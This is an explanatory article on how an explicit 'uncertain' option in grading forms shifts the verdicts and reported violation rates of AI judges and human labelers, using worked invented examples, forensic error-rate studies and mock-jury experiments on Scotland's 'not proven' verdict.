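# How an explicit "uncertain" option changes the judgments of AI graders and human labelers

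## Where graders meet an "uncertain" option and what is at stake

Developers of AI systems rely largely on grading to find out how good their models' outputs are and whether any break the rules. A person or another AI model reads an output and picks a verdict from a short list, such as "correct" or "incorrect", "harmful" or "harmless". The grades go into training data, test scores and decisions about which outputs users see. Some lists also include an explicit *uncertain option* for cases that the grader cannot or will not decide. Its labels include "uncertain", "unknown", "can't tell", "ambiguous" and "maybe". Adding this option can change how many outputs are recorded as bad.

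### One answer, graded twice

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a borderline case. AI models were checking answers from OpenAI's models against the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how those models should behave. A user had asked, for educational purposes, for a step-by-step breakdown of a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's proprietary algorithm, then gave a simplified teaching example. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answer compliant because it revealed nothing proprietary and served a legitimate purpose. OpenAI's o3 judged it a violation of the section "Avoid regulated advice" because it considered the answer financial advice, given without a disclaimer or a suggestion to consult a qualified adviser.

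Both readings are defensible. A grader who leans slightly toward the second and can choose only "violates the rule" or "does not" will tick "violates", and the record will show one violation. If the form also has an "uncertain" box, the same grader may well tick that for the same loan answer, and the record will show no violation.

Some invented numbers show what this does to a whole batch. Suppose that 100 outputs include 20 plain violations, 70 plainly acceptable answers and 10 cases like the loan answer. Graders who must choose call 6 of those 10 violations and clear the other 4. With an uncertain option, suppose that all 10 go there. The violation rate then depends on what the evaluator does with them:

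| Treatment of the 10 borderline outputs | Recorded violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertain option; graders split 6 to 4 | 26 of 100 | 26% |
| "Uncertain" counts as no violation | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Evaluator leaves "uncertain" outputs out | 20 of 90 | 22% |
| "Uncertain" counts as half a violation | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| "Uncertain" counts as a violation | 30 of 100 | 30% |

The first row is a *forced choice*, in which the grader must pick one substantive verdict. "Violates" is the *adverse verdict*, the one that counts against the thing judged, like "guilty" in court or "harmful", "dishonest" or "failed" in other grading schemes. *Coverage* is the share of items that receive a substantive verdict. It is 100% under the forced choice and 90% once the ten borderline outputs go to "uncertain". The *draw* is the number or share of items that move from each substantive verdict to "uncertain",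 here 6 from "violates" and 4 from "does not".

A forced choice between "yes" and "no" also hides whether a rater found both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this may happen even when the rater is careful, a condition known as *rating indeterminacy*. If such a rater picks "yes", nobody who reads the data later can tell that answer from the "yes" of a rater who saw no other possibility. One fix they describe is to add a "Maybe" option and instruct raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. Without that instruction, raters could also choose "Maybe" because they are tired or lack a fact they need.

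### Preference labels

Much chatbot training relies on comparisons. A *human labeler*, a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs or other data, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, which learns to give any output a score, and then use the scores to train the chatbot.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 such comparisons. Labelers could rate either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other (six options), or choose a seventh, "Neither response is valid". The seventh option was for rejecting both responses, so labelers had no way to call them equal or to say that they could not tell which was better. Three to five people labeled each pair independently. The team dropped every pair that any labeler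 had marked invalid, then averaged the three scores that agreed most closely for each remaining pair.

Ties reappeared at that step. The scale ran from −3 to 3 with no zero, but scores of −1, 1 and 1 average to a third, which rounds to zero. The team published the pairs that had a final score of zero but left them out of reward-model training. The dataset therefore had a middle category that no labeler had chosen, made up of pairs on which labelers had leaned in opposite directions.

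Strictly, a *tie* is a judgment that two outputs are equally good. A labeler can be quite sure of that, so a tie is different from being unable to tell which output is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants had "about the same" in the middle of a five-point scale and no separate option for doubt, so those who could not decide probably chose the middle too. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" for equally good responses or "Both bad / cannot judge". This separates ties from doubt, but the second option combines a definite finding, that both answers are wrong, with items that nobody could judge reliably.

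Comparisons also have no ordinary negative verdict, since every label in favor of one response counts against the other. The worry is more about what the reward model learns from close calls than about leniency. Close calls are a particular concern because the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores, uses only wins and losses.

### AI judges

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, a practice also called "LLM-as-a-judge". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, AI models and people. Code, such as a test that a program must pass, is fast and cheap but brittle when many different answers would be acceptable. Human experts are slow and expensive, but they are the standard against which engineers check the other graders. AI judges can grade open-ended work at scale, provided that someone calibrates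 them against people. The article recommends giving the judge "a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information it needs, so that it doesn't hallucinate grounds for a verdict.

Many current designs have no "uncertain" option. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,458 items drawn from research tasks and coding sessions. For each item, the judge receives the record of the work and a single requirement, and must return 1 if the work meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

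*Ternary Judge (True/False/Uncertain)*, a template in software for scoring model answers from the American health company CVS Health, has the judge label each answer "incorrect", "uncertain" or "correct". The software converts these labels to 0, 0.5 and 1, so "uncertain" works as a middle grade. A model whose hundred answers are all labeled "uncertain" gets the same average as a model with fifty right and fifty wrong, although a developer would need to respond to the two results quite differently.

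How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish content filtering, where the judge's rating determines whether an output is allowed or suppressed, from prevalence estimation, where an evaluator measures how common a property such as toxic language is. When estimating prevalence, an evaluator can report undecided cases as a third figure. A filter must eventually allow or suppress each output, so somebody has to convert "uncertain" into one of those decisions or hold the output until a person has reviewed it.

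### Oversight rubrics

Developers and outside researchers also use graders to decide whether a model has misbehaved, for instance by breaking a policy, deceiving a user or taking a political side. Here too, the grader is often an AI judge. Unlike in other uses, an adverse verdict resembles an accusation, and the written rules, or *rubric*, tend to depend on words whose meaning is open to dispute.

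*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently. To apply it, the judge model has to settle on one interpretation of these terms and then decide whether borderline cases fit. The final score doesn't show the other interpretations that would have produced a different one.

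In their check of OpenAI's Model Spec, Zhang and colleagues let each of their three AI judges answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The prompt reserved "ambiguous" for responses on which the spec itself is unclear, whereas Anthropic's "Unknown" concerns missing information. A judge might have every relevant fact about the loan answer and still find the rule unclear. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 both had "ambiguous" available when they graded that answer, but they gave firm, opposite verdicts. Offering the option therefore does not ensure that a grader uses it where an onlooker would expect.

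In their main analysis, the researchers counted "ambiguous" together with "non-compliant" and called both "problematic". This is sensible when looking for gaps in a rulebook, because an unclear rule is itself a problem. But treating the combined figure as the rate at which models broke the rules would overstate that rate.

### The not proven verdict

Scottish criminal courts long had a third verdict, "not proven", beside guilty and not guilty. It acquitted the accused exactly as not guilty did (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022, *Beyond Doubt*), and judges told jurors only that they had two verdicts of acquittal with the same consequences. The law did not define the difference, according to the factsheet on the Scottish Government's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill*, and after either verdict prosecutors could retry the person for the same offense only in very limited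 circumstances. In the 17th century, Scottish juries came to rule on whether individual facts were proven and left the question of guilt to the judge. A jury in 1728 re-established the right to find an accused person not guilty, and the older wording survived as a second form of acquittal. The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026. On the same date, the majority needed for a conviction rose from a simple majority to two-thirds of the 15 jurors (Scottish Government, *Abolition of not proven verdict*), so a comparison of conviction rates before and after that date will reflect both changes.

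### What the third option takes from the other two

Defenders of the not proven verdict said it protected people from wrongful conviction, because jurors who might otherwise have convicted on evidence that fell just short could choose it instead. Chalmers and colleagues dispute this, and mock-jury experiments have tested it. If the defenders were right, some cases that ended in not proven would otherwise have ended in guilty. But the verdict could instead have been used by jurors who were going to acquit anyway and wanted to signal that they suspected the accused, in which case the number of convictions would not have changed.

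The same question arises for AI graders. When a designer adds an "uncertain" option, does it replace adverse verdicts, favorable ones, or both, and in what proportion?

The effect of an "uncertain" option on the reported violation rate depends on the counting rule. If "uncertain" counts as no violation, each verdict that moves there from "violates" removes a violation from the record, and a move from "does not" changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues count "ambiguous" as a problem, so a move from "non-compliant" to "ambiguous" leaves a judge's count of problems unchanged, and a move from "compliant" adds one. In the invented batch of 100 outputs, the same verdicts lower the reported rate from 26% to 20% under the first rule and raise it to 30% under the second. A lower rate is not good or bad in itself, because some of the six forced "violates" verdicts may have been false alarms, and some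 may have been real violations that will now go unrecorded.

Juries may be a poor guide to how graders behave, for two reasons. First, the "not proven" verdict had one fixed legal effect, and jurors were told what it was. An "uncertain" on an AI output might earn half a point, remove the item from a dataset, count as a problem or send the case to a human reviewer, and the grader may not know which. Second, even criminal jurors with only two verdicts have a rule for doubt, which is to acquit if the evidence does not meet the standard of proof. A yes-or-no rubric may give graders no such rule.

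Jurors also deliberate before they vote, and Chalmers and colleagues complain that the not proven verdict lets them settle on a compromise. The HelpSteer3-Preference labelers and the AI judges used by Zhang and colleagues worked separately, and their judgments were combined by majority vote or averaging. Graders who work alone can't use "uncertain" as a compromise with each other, but nobody is there to object if they choose it without much effort.

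Finally, the grader may be a person or a model. A person may choose "uncertain" out of real doubt, to save effort or to avoid blame for a harsh verdict. An AI judge's choice depends on its training and the wording of its prompt, and two models may respond differently to the same three options. Juries and survey respondents are people, so evidence about them bears most directly on human labelers. Tests on AI judges are needed to show how far it applies to them.

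## How to measure what the added option does

An evaluator can measure the effect of an uncertain option by randomly assigning graders to a form with two verdicts or one that adds "uncertain", then comparing the verdict counts. Random assignment matters because graders who choose the three-option form may already be more cautious. Both groups should grade the same outputs, since a harder batch would change the verdicts under either form.

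### Comparing the counts

Suppose the experiment uses 1,000 outputs and gives these (invented) results:

| Form | Flagged | Passed | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 200 | 800 | – |
| Three options | 170 | 650 | 180 |

The "uncertain" option drew 30 of the 200 flagged outputs (15%) and 150 of the 800 passed ones (about 19%), or 18% of all outputs. A proportional draw would have taken that same 18% from each side, which is 36 flagged outputs and 144 passed ones. The option therefore took slightly fewer flagged outputs than a proportional draw would have.

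That difference is only six outputs, which could easily be due to chance. Even the drop from 200 flags to 170 is uncertain. If the two groups had graded separate random samples of 1,000 outputs, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 6.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.4. Giving both groups the same outputs and pairing the verdicts by output narrows the interval, while relying on a handful of graders, each with their own habits, widens it.

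Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *MuSeToM*, ran a test of this kind on four AI models. The question was whether a character in a story had changed a belief after noticing something. In one of the benchmark's stories, a barista has filled a pitcher with oat milk and then sees a carton of almond milk nearby, which is relevant to what she believes is in the pitcher but doesn't settle it. For this test, the researchers selected 30 stories from the benchmark, each with three clues: one strong enough to change the belief, one relevant but too weak, and one irrelevant. Each model answered all 90 items with a yes-or-no choice, and again with a third option for "not enough information to tell". That makes 120 answers per type of clue and format:

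| Clue | "Changed", two options | "Changed", three options |
|---|---|---|
| Strong enough | 92 | 71 |
| Relevant but too weak | 50 | 42 |
| Irrelevant | 21 | 10 |

"Changed" was the right answer only for the strong clues, so on net the option removed 19 wrong "changed" verdicts but also 21 right ones. On the weak clues, 46 answers moved to the new option. "Did not change", the right answer there, fell from 70 to 32, a drop of 54%, while "changed" fell by only 16%. An evaluator who tracked only the "changed" verdicts would therefore have missed most of the option's effect.

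The result also depended on the wording. When Chan and colleagues asked the question more neutrally, "changed" verdicts on the strong clues fell only from 85 to 80. They collected one answer from each model on each item in each condition and reshuffled the order of the options between conditions, so some of these differences may be noise.

A new option usually brings new instructions, which can also change verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten AI models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, using prompts of varying detail. Accuracy hardly changed, but the judges became stricter as the prompts grew longer. The share of their mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. If the three-option form has an extra paragraph about borderline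 cases, the two-option form should have a matching one that tells graders to pick the closer verdict. Otherwise, the experiment can't separate the effect of the option from the effect of the paragraph.

### Net and individual movement

Comparing two groups shows only net movement. The 30 missing flags could be 30 outputs that went straight from "flagged" to "uncertain", or the balance of a good deal of traffic in both directions. Both columns below produce exactly the totals in the 1,000-output example:

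| Forced choice | With the option | Simple case | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 170 | 150 |
| Flagged | Uncertain | 30 | 35 |
| Flagged | Passed | 0 | 15 |
| Passed | Flagged | 0 | 20 |
| Passed | Uncertain | 150 | 145 |
| Passed | Passed | 650 | 635 |

To tell these cases apart, the same grader has to judge the same outputs under both forms. Even then, some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the option. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) looked at firearms examiners who compared the same sets of bullets twice, with the same list of possible conclusions each time. In 1,855 repeated comparisons of bullets from different guns, the examiners chose "elimination", meaning different guns, 640 times on one occasion and 649 times on the other, but only 514 comparisons received that conclusion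 both times. Overall, 35% of conclusions changed. Some of those changes were between three grades of "inconclusive", but 16% of conclusions still changed after the study merged the three.

Graders sometimes change their verdict on the same output by chance, so a repeated test needs a baseline. The evaluator can get one by having graders judge some outputs twice under the *same* form. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) do this when testing AI judges for bias in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They send the unchanged prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that flip from the share that flip when they alter the prompt. They call the difference the "excess". It can slightly understate the effect on an inconsistent judge, because a chance flip sometimes cancels a real one.

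The baseline is most useful for interpreting switches between "flagged" and "passed". The mixed case has 35 of these per 1,000 items, and if repeating the forced choice alone produces about as many, the option probably caused none of them. Moves to "uncertain" need separate treatment because repeating a two-option form can never produce one.

### Carry-over when people grade twice

An AI judge can grade an output under both forms in separate requests, with no memory of the first when it answers the second. Human labelers remember earlier cases, so someone who marked the loan answer "uncertain" last week may repeat the verdict they were leaning toward, or may have thought about the case since and become surer. The firearms study reduced this problem by disguising the repeats, with at least one other mailing of bullets between the two examinations.

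Evaluators can also randomize the order, so that half the graders start with two options and half with three. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what such a design measures. Write $\tau$ for the true effect of the option and $\delta$ for the carry-over gap, the difference between what graders carry into the second round in one order and in the other. Then:

- the first round alone measures $\tau$
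- the second round alone measures $\tau + \delta$
- the two rounds pooled measure $\tau + \delta/2$.

For example, suppose the option lowers the flag rate by 3 points. Graders who start with three options stay cautious in their later forced-choice round, where their flag rate is 2 points lower than it would otherwise be. Graders in the other order carry nothing over. The measured fall is then 3 points in the first round, 1 point in the second, and 2 points when the rounds are pooled. If both orders had the same carry-over, the two rounds would give the same estimate, and pooling them would give the correct answer.

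Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, a test for carry-over has less statistical power than a test of the main effect using the first round alone. So a study too small to detect the main effect without pooling the rounds is also too small to establish that pooling is safe just because the test finds no carry-over. They recommend giving reasons to expect a small gap and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

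Survey experiments disagree about how much repeated measurement changes the results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found across six studies that measuring people repeatedly mostly gave the same results as measuring them once, with much better precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six classic experiments with 13,163 people, and Liu and Zhang cite a later version of that work as finding somewhat smaller effects under repetition. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found signs of larger effects, apparently because a second question gave people a chance to revise their views. These experiments studied political attitudes, not grading,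 so an evaluator can't assume even the direction of the bias. The safest plan is to treat the first round as the main result and use the second to study how individual judgments change.

### Three violation rates from one set of verdicts

In the 1,000-output example, the forced choice gave a violation rate of 20%. With the option, the rate depends on how the evaluator counts the 180 uncertain outputs:

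| Treatment of "uncertain" | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as passed | 170 / 1,000 | 17% |
| Left out | 170 / 820 | 20.7% |
| Counts as flagged | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |

As with the earlier batch of 100 outputs, the rate seems to fall or rise depending on the counting rule. Evaluators should report all three figures and the raw counts so that readers can see how much of any change comes from that rule.

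The middle figure leaves out uncertain outputs, which raises the rate whenever the option takes a smaller share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones, as it does here (15% against 19%). If the option had taken the same percentage of each, the rate would have stayed at 20% (164 out of 820).

The forced-choice rate of 20% lies between the two extremes, 17% and 35%, as it must if adding the option changes only the verdicts on doubtful cases. Where it falls in that range depends on how graders resolve doubt when they have to choose, so the forced choice isn't a neutral baseline. Guerdan and colleagues model this as the probability that a rater who finds both answers reasonable picks "yes". If the 180 uncertain outputs are cases of this kind, the graders in the example flagged 30 of them under the forced choice, or one in six. Had they flagged 60% of them, the forced-choice rate would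 have been 27.8%, with no change in what they believed about any output.

Forensic scientists have also disagreed about whether to count inconclusive decisions when calculating an error rate. In one study, handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers, and in 114 of them wrongly attributed the samples to a single writer. The study reported an error rate of 3.1%. Kukucka objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022) that the total included 547 inconclusive decisions, and that the rate was 3.6% without them.

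The way uncertain answers are counted can also change which grader looks best. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares AI judges that score agents' use of software tools as 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers replaced every 0.5 with whichever full verdict matched the automatic check, the new ranking of judges had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). This is an extreme case because the replacement rule counted every 0.5 as correct, which favored the judges that gave 0.5 most often.

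### A model with two cutoffs

A simple model helps explain why an uncertain option would draw answers from flags but not passes, or the reverse. Suppose a grader reads an output and arrives at a probability $p$ that it breaks the rule. Under a forced choice, the grader flags the output if $p$ is above a single cutoff $c$ and passes it otherwise. With the option, the grader flags the output if $p$ is above a high cutoff $h$, passes it if $p$ is below a low cutoff $l$, and answers "uncertain" in between. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) describes the "inconclusive" verdict in firearms analysis in the same way.

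Take a grader who thinks it 60% likely that the loan answer breaks the rule. With $c$ at 50%, the forced choice produces a flag. With $l$ at 20% and $h$ at 80%, the same belief produces "uncertain". What happens across a whole batch depends on where the old cutoff lies relative to the new ones:

| Position of the cutoffs | Effect of adding the option |
|---|---|
| $l < c < h$ | Takes from both sides |
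| $l < c$ and $h = c$ | Takes only from passed outputs; flags stay the same |
| $l = c$ and $h > c$ | Takes only from flagged outputs |
| $h < c$ | Takes only from passed outputs, and some others go from passed to flagged |

The effect of the added option therefore depends heavily on the forced-choice instructions. If graders are told to pick the likelier verdict, $c$ is around 50%. Flags then include many cases that graders only lean toward flagging, so adding the option will probably move both flags and passes to "uncertain". If graders are told to flag only when nearly certain, $c$ may already be around 90%. Most doubtful outputs are then among the passes, and a grader who keeps the same standard for flagging will move only passes to "uncertain".

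The not proven verdict was an acquittal, so in law it should have replaced only not guilty verdicts. A juror who would convict when offered two verdicts had no legal reason to do otherwise on the same evidence when offered three. If adding such a verdict lowers convictions by more than chance, some jurors have raised their standard of proof, so $h$ has risen above $c$. The same reasoning applies to a grading scheme whose rules treat "uncertain" as a kind of pass. An unchanged number of flags is weaker evidence that the standard has held, because some graders may have raised their cutoff while others lowered it.

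The size of the draw also depends on the outputs. In the 1,000-output example, the model would place 30 outputs between $c$ and $h$, and 150 between $l$ and $c$. Cutoffs at equal distances from $c$ could produce that result if most of the outputs were probably fine. The same graders could show quite a different draw on a batch with more violations, so a draw measured on one dataset may not carry over to another. (How costly each kind of mistake is should determine where the cutoffs go.)

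A single probability also doesn't show why there is doubt. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2017), in *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions*, note that a model may predict 50% because it has no evidence to go on, or because it has equally strong evidence on both sides. Graders are also uncertain for these different reasons, and the two-cutoff model treats both the same.

### Why accuracy rises when hard items leave

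Adding an uncertain option nearly always makes the remaining verdicts look more accurate. Suppose that graders in the 1,000-output example are right about 95% of the 820 outputs they decide, and would be right about only 60% of the other 180 if they had to choose. Under the forced choice, they get 779 + 108 = 887 right, or 88.7%. With the option, accuracy among decided outputs is 95%, but the graders haven't judged any output better than before, and the number of correct verdicts has fallen from 887 to 779.

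Agreement between graders rises for the same reason. If two graders make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 90% of the easier outputs and 52% of the harder ones. Their overall agreement is 84% across all 1,000 outputs and 90% once the harder ones are excluded.

Krstajic and colleagues found this pattern in computer models that classify chemicals. One model, which predicted whether compounds cause mutations, had an error rate of 20.1% when it classified every compound. Labeling predictions between 49% and 51% "uncertain" removed 1.1% of the compounds and lowered the error rate to 19.7%. Widening the band to 48–52% removed 2.3% and lowered it to 19.4%. In all their examples, a wider band lowered the error rate among the remaining predictions, so the results did not show how wide the band should be.

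Accuracy therefore means little without coverage. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, give the limiting case: a method that answers "inconclusive" every time makes no errors and is useless. They recommend publishing the full table of true states against verdicts, from which readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, did this for 228 firearms examiners. Adding up their results for two models of gun gives:

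| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 |

When the cartridge cases came from different guns, the examiners were right in 99% of the comparisons they decided, but they correctly identified only about 64% of all such pairs as coming from different guns. These pairs made up about half of all comparisons but 85% of the inconclusive ones, so most inconclusive verdicts were on evidence that would have helped an innocent suspect. Evaluators of AI outputs can check whether "uncertain" verdicts are similarly skewed by including outputs whose correct verdict they already know.

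An evaluator can compare two graders fairly by holding coverage, the share of items each one judges, constant. Research on AI models that decline to answer some questions, including *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), does this by ranking a model's answers by confidence and plotting the error rate as coverage grows from the most confident answers to all of them. An evaluator can then compare two models at, say, 82% coverage, where neither gains by skipping more questions.

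The randomized experiment allows a more direct check, because both groups graded the same outputs. The evaluator calculates the forced-choice group's accuracy on the 820 outputs that the three-option group decided. If that accuracy is also about 95%, the apparent improvement came from excluding the hard cases. If it is clearly lower, the option may have changed how people graded the outputs they decided.

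## What a third verdict did in jury experiments

Since 2007, researchers have run a series of experiments comparing juries that can choose between two verdicts with juries that can choose among three. They use mock trials because the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids questioning real Scottish jurors about their deliberations. Volunteers are randomly assigned two or three verdict options, the third being "not proven", then read, hear or watch a staged case and give a verdict.

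### Sixty-four mock juries

The largest of these experiments is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019), in which 863 members of the public deliberated in 64 juries. The participants, recruited in Edinburgh and Glasgow, roughly matched the Scottish population in age and sex. Three of the five researchers, Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, later argued in *Beyond Doubt* for abolishing the third verdict.

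Each jury watched one of two films, about an hour long. One showed a rape trial in which the accused said the complainer had consented. The other showed an assault trial in which the accused said he had acted in self-defense. A retired judge played the judge, and actors played everyone else. The researchers wrote both scripts so that the evidence was finely balanced, because a one-sided case would have given jurors little reason to consider a third verdict.

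The versions of each film differed only at the end, when the judge told the jury which verdicts it could return and how many members had to agree. Half the juries could choose between two verdicts and half among three. The researchers also varied jury size (12 or 15) and the voting rule (simple majority or unanimity), which made eight combinations per film, with four juries in each. Jurors wrote down the verdict they favored, deliberated for up to 90 minutes, then wrote down their view again.

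| Verdict favored | Before, two verdicts | Before, three verdicts | After, two verdicts | After, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 38% | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Not guilty | 62% | 23% | 69% | 14% |
| Not proven | – | 50% | – | 65% |

(Some columns add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Before deliberation, adding a third verdict reduced guilty votes from 38% to 28%, a drop of about a quarter, and not guilty votes from 62% to 23%, a drop of just over three fifths. Half of the jurors who could choose the third verdict did so. If it had drawn votes proportionally from the other two, guilty would have lost 19 points and not guilty 31, so guilty lost only about half of what its share of the vote would predict.

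Guilty verdicts did fall by ten points, though, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 points. Because "not proven" was legally an acquittal, just like "not guilty", the fall suggests that some jurors wanted stronger proof before convicting once they had a second way to acquit.

Among jurors who chose either guilty or not guilty, the guilty share rose from 38% to about 55% (28 out of 51), because not guilty had lost much more support than guilty did. An analyst who left out the not proven votes would conclude that the third verdict had made jurors harsher, even though fewer of them wanted to convict.

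The verdicts of whole juries look different again:

| Juries | Guilty | Not guilty | Not proven | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with two verdicts | 3 | 24 | – | 5 |
| 32 with three verdicts | 4 | 2 | 24 | 2 |

These totals show no fall in convictions, but there were too few convictions to reliably detect one. Even if none of the three-verdict juries had convicted, the difference of 3 to 0 could easily have been due to chance. The change in acquittals is much clearer, since 24 of the 26 three-verdict juries that acquitted chose not proven.

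The views jurors recorded before deliberating are the closest comparison for graders who work alone. They are also the cleanest statistical evidence, because 12 or 15 people who have argued with each other for an hour no longer give independent answers.

### Smaller experiments and why they seem to disagree

Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007) ran the first experiments with Australian volunteers and reported them in *Guilty, not guilty, or …?*. In one, 104 people read a murder case and a civil case in which a city council faced a negligence claim over a death. Each person, working alone, chose from either two or three possible verdicts, then judged again with the other set. Counting only first verdicts, guilty verdicts in the murder case fell from 9 of 52 with two options to 5 of 52 with three, while findings against the council rose from 26 to 33. In another experiment, which used an audio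 recording of a homicide trial, guilty verdicts fell from 6 of 24 to 2 of 24 with the third option.

Smithson and colleagues concluded that offering a not proven verdict reduces "full acquittals", meaning not guilty verdicts, more than it reduces convictions. The Scottish Government researchers objected to the term because a not proven verdict is also a full acquittal in Scotland. They argued that a move from guilty to not proven matters more than a move from not guilty to not proven, because only the first changes the outcome for the accused.

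*A third verdict option* (Hope, Greene and colleagues, 2008) reports two studies. In the first, 104 people read a summary of a sexual assault trial. Of the 44 people given two verdicts to choose from, 27 (61%) voted to convict, compared with 31 of the 60 given three (52%). That difference could be due to chance. In the second study, 142 people in 28 small juries considered an assault case with weak, moderate or strong evidence. Across all three versions, 35% favored conviction with two verdicts and 22% with three, but the number of verdicts made a detectable difference only when the evidence was moderate. This fits the two-cutoff model, because a small change in the standard of proof should affect few jurors when the evidence strongly favors one side.

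In *The Bastard verdict* (2019), Curley, MacLean and colleagues played six-minute recordings of homicide cases to 128 people, 114 of them students. Each person judged one case with two verdicts available, guilty and not guilty, and another with a third, not proven. The main comparison used only the first verdict each person gave. With two verdicts, 25 of 64 people chose guilty and 39 not guilty. With three, 18 of 64 chose guilty, 12 not guilty and 34 not proven. The team reported a statistically significant fall in not guilty verdicts and no significant change in guilty ones, and concluded that the not proven option does not sway jurors away from guilty.

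A fall from 25 to 18 out of 64 is a fall from 39% to 28%, almost exactly the same as in the Scottish Government experiment. A study with 64 people in each group would detect a real gap of that size only about one time in four, while a study with more than 430 in each group would detect it nearly nine times in ten. The two experiments therefore differ mainly in whether they had enough jurors to distinguish the fall from chance.

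Curley, MacLean and colleagues also had people rate how guilty they thought the accused was after each piece of evidence. The total ratings were nearly the same under both systems, 82.9 and 80.8 out of 154. This suggests that the third verdict changed how jurors turned their beliefs into verdicts more than it changed the beliefs themselves. But each total combined eleven ratings from the opening statement onward, so it could hide a small shift at the end.

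The paper describes the fall in not guilty verdicts as a violation of the regularity principle, a rule of rational choice that adding an option should never make an existing option *more* popular. A fall doesn't violate that rule. The rise in findings against the city council would, but seven extra verdicts among 52 people could easily be chance.

In *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024) combined these experiments with the Scottish Government's and with a 2022 experiment by Curley, Munro and others, in which jurors watched a 53-minute film of a re-enacted trial. They used only the verdicts jurors gave before deliberating in the Scottish Government experiment, and included both cases from *The Bastard verdict*.

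| Mock trial | Format | Guilty, two verdicts | Guilty, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithson and colleagues, homicide | Text | 9 of 52 (17%) | 5 of 52 (10%) |
| Smithson and colleagues, negligence | Text | 26 of 52 (50%) | 33 of 52 (63%) |
| Smithson and colleagues, homicide | Audio | 6 of 24 (25%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Hope and colleagues, sexual assault | Text | 27 of 44 (61%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
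| Hope and colleagues, assault | Text | 24 of 69 (35%) | 16 of 73 (22%) |
| Scottish Government, rape | Film | 95 of 214 (44%) | 75 of 215 (35%) |
| Scottish Government, assault | Film | 69 of 216 (32%) | 43 of 218 (20%) |
| Curley, MacLean and colleagues, first case | Audio | 27 of 64 (42%) | 14 of 64 (22%) |
| Curley, MacLean and colleagues, second case | Audio | 15 of 64 (23%) | 12 of 64 (19%) |
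| Curley, Munro and others (2022) | Film | 46 of 78 (59%) | 28 of 79 (35%) |

Guilty verdicts fell in nine of the ten trials, although only three of the drops were statistically significant on their own. Overall, the share of jurors who convicted fell from 39.2% with two verdicts to 28.7% with three, a relative drop of about 27%. After allowing for differences between the trials, Jackson and colleagues estimated that the odds of conviction (convictions divided by acquittals) were 0.59 times as high with three verdicts as with two, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.76. The odds of a not guilty verdict fell much more, to 0.12 times their two-verdict level.

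The total of 1,778 "jurors" counts verdicts, which came from about 1,550 people because some judged two cases. The Scottish Government experiment supplied nearly half of the verdicts, but the result doesn't depend on it. In the other eight trials, the conviction rates were 40% and 30%.

The one exception, the negligence claim, was a civil case against a council, so a finding against the council didn't make anyone a criminal. Leaving it out lowers the estimated odds ratio slightly, to 0.55. A lack of realism doesn't seem to explain the fall either, because all three filmed trials show a fall, and the 2022 film experiment has the largest in the table.

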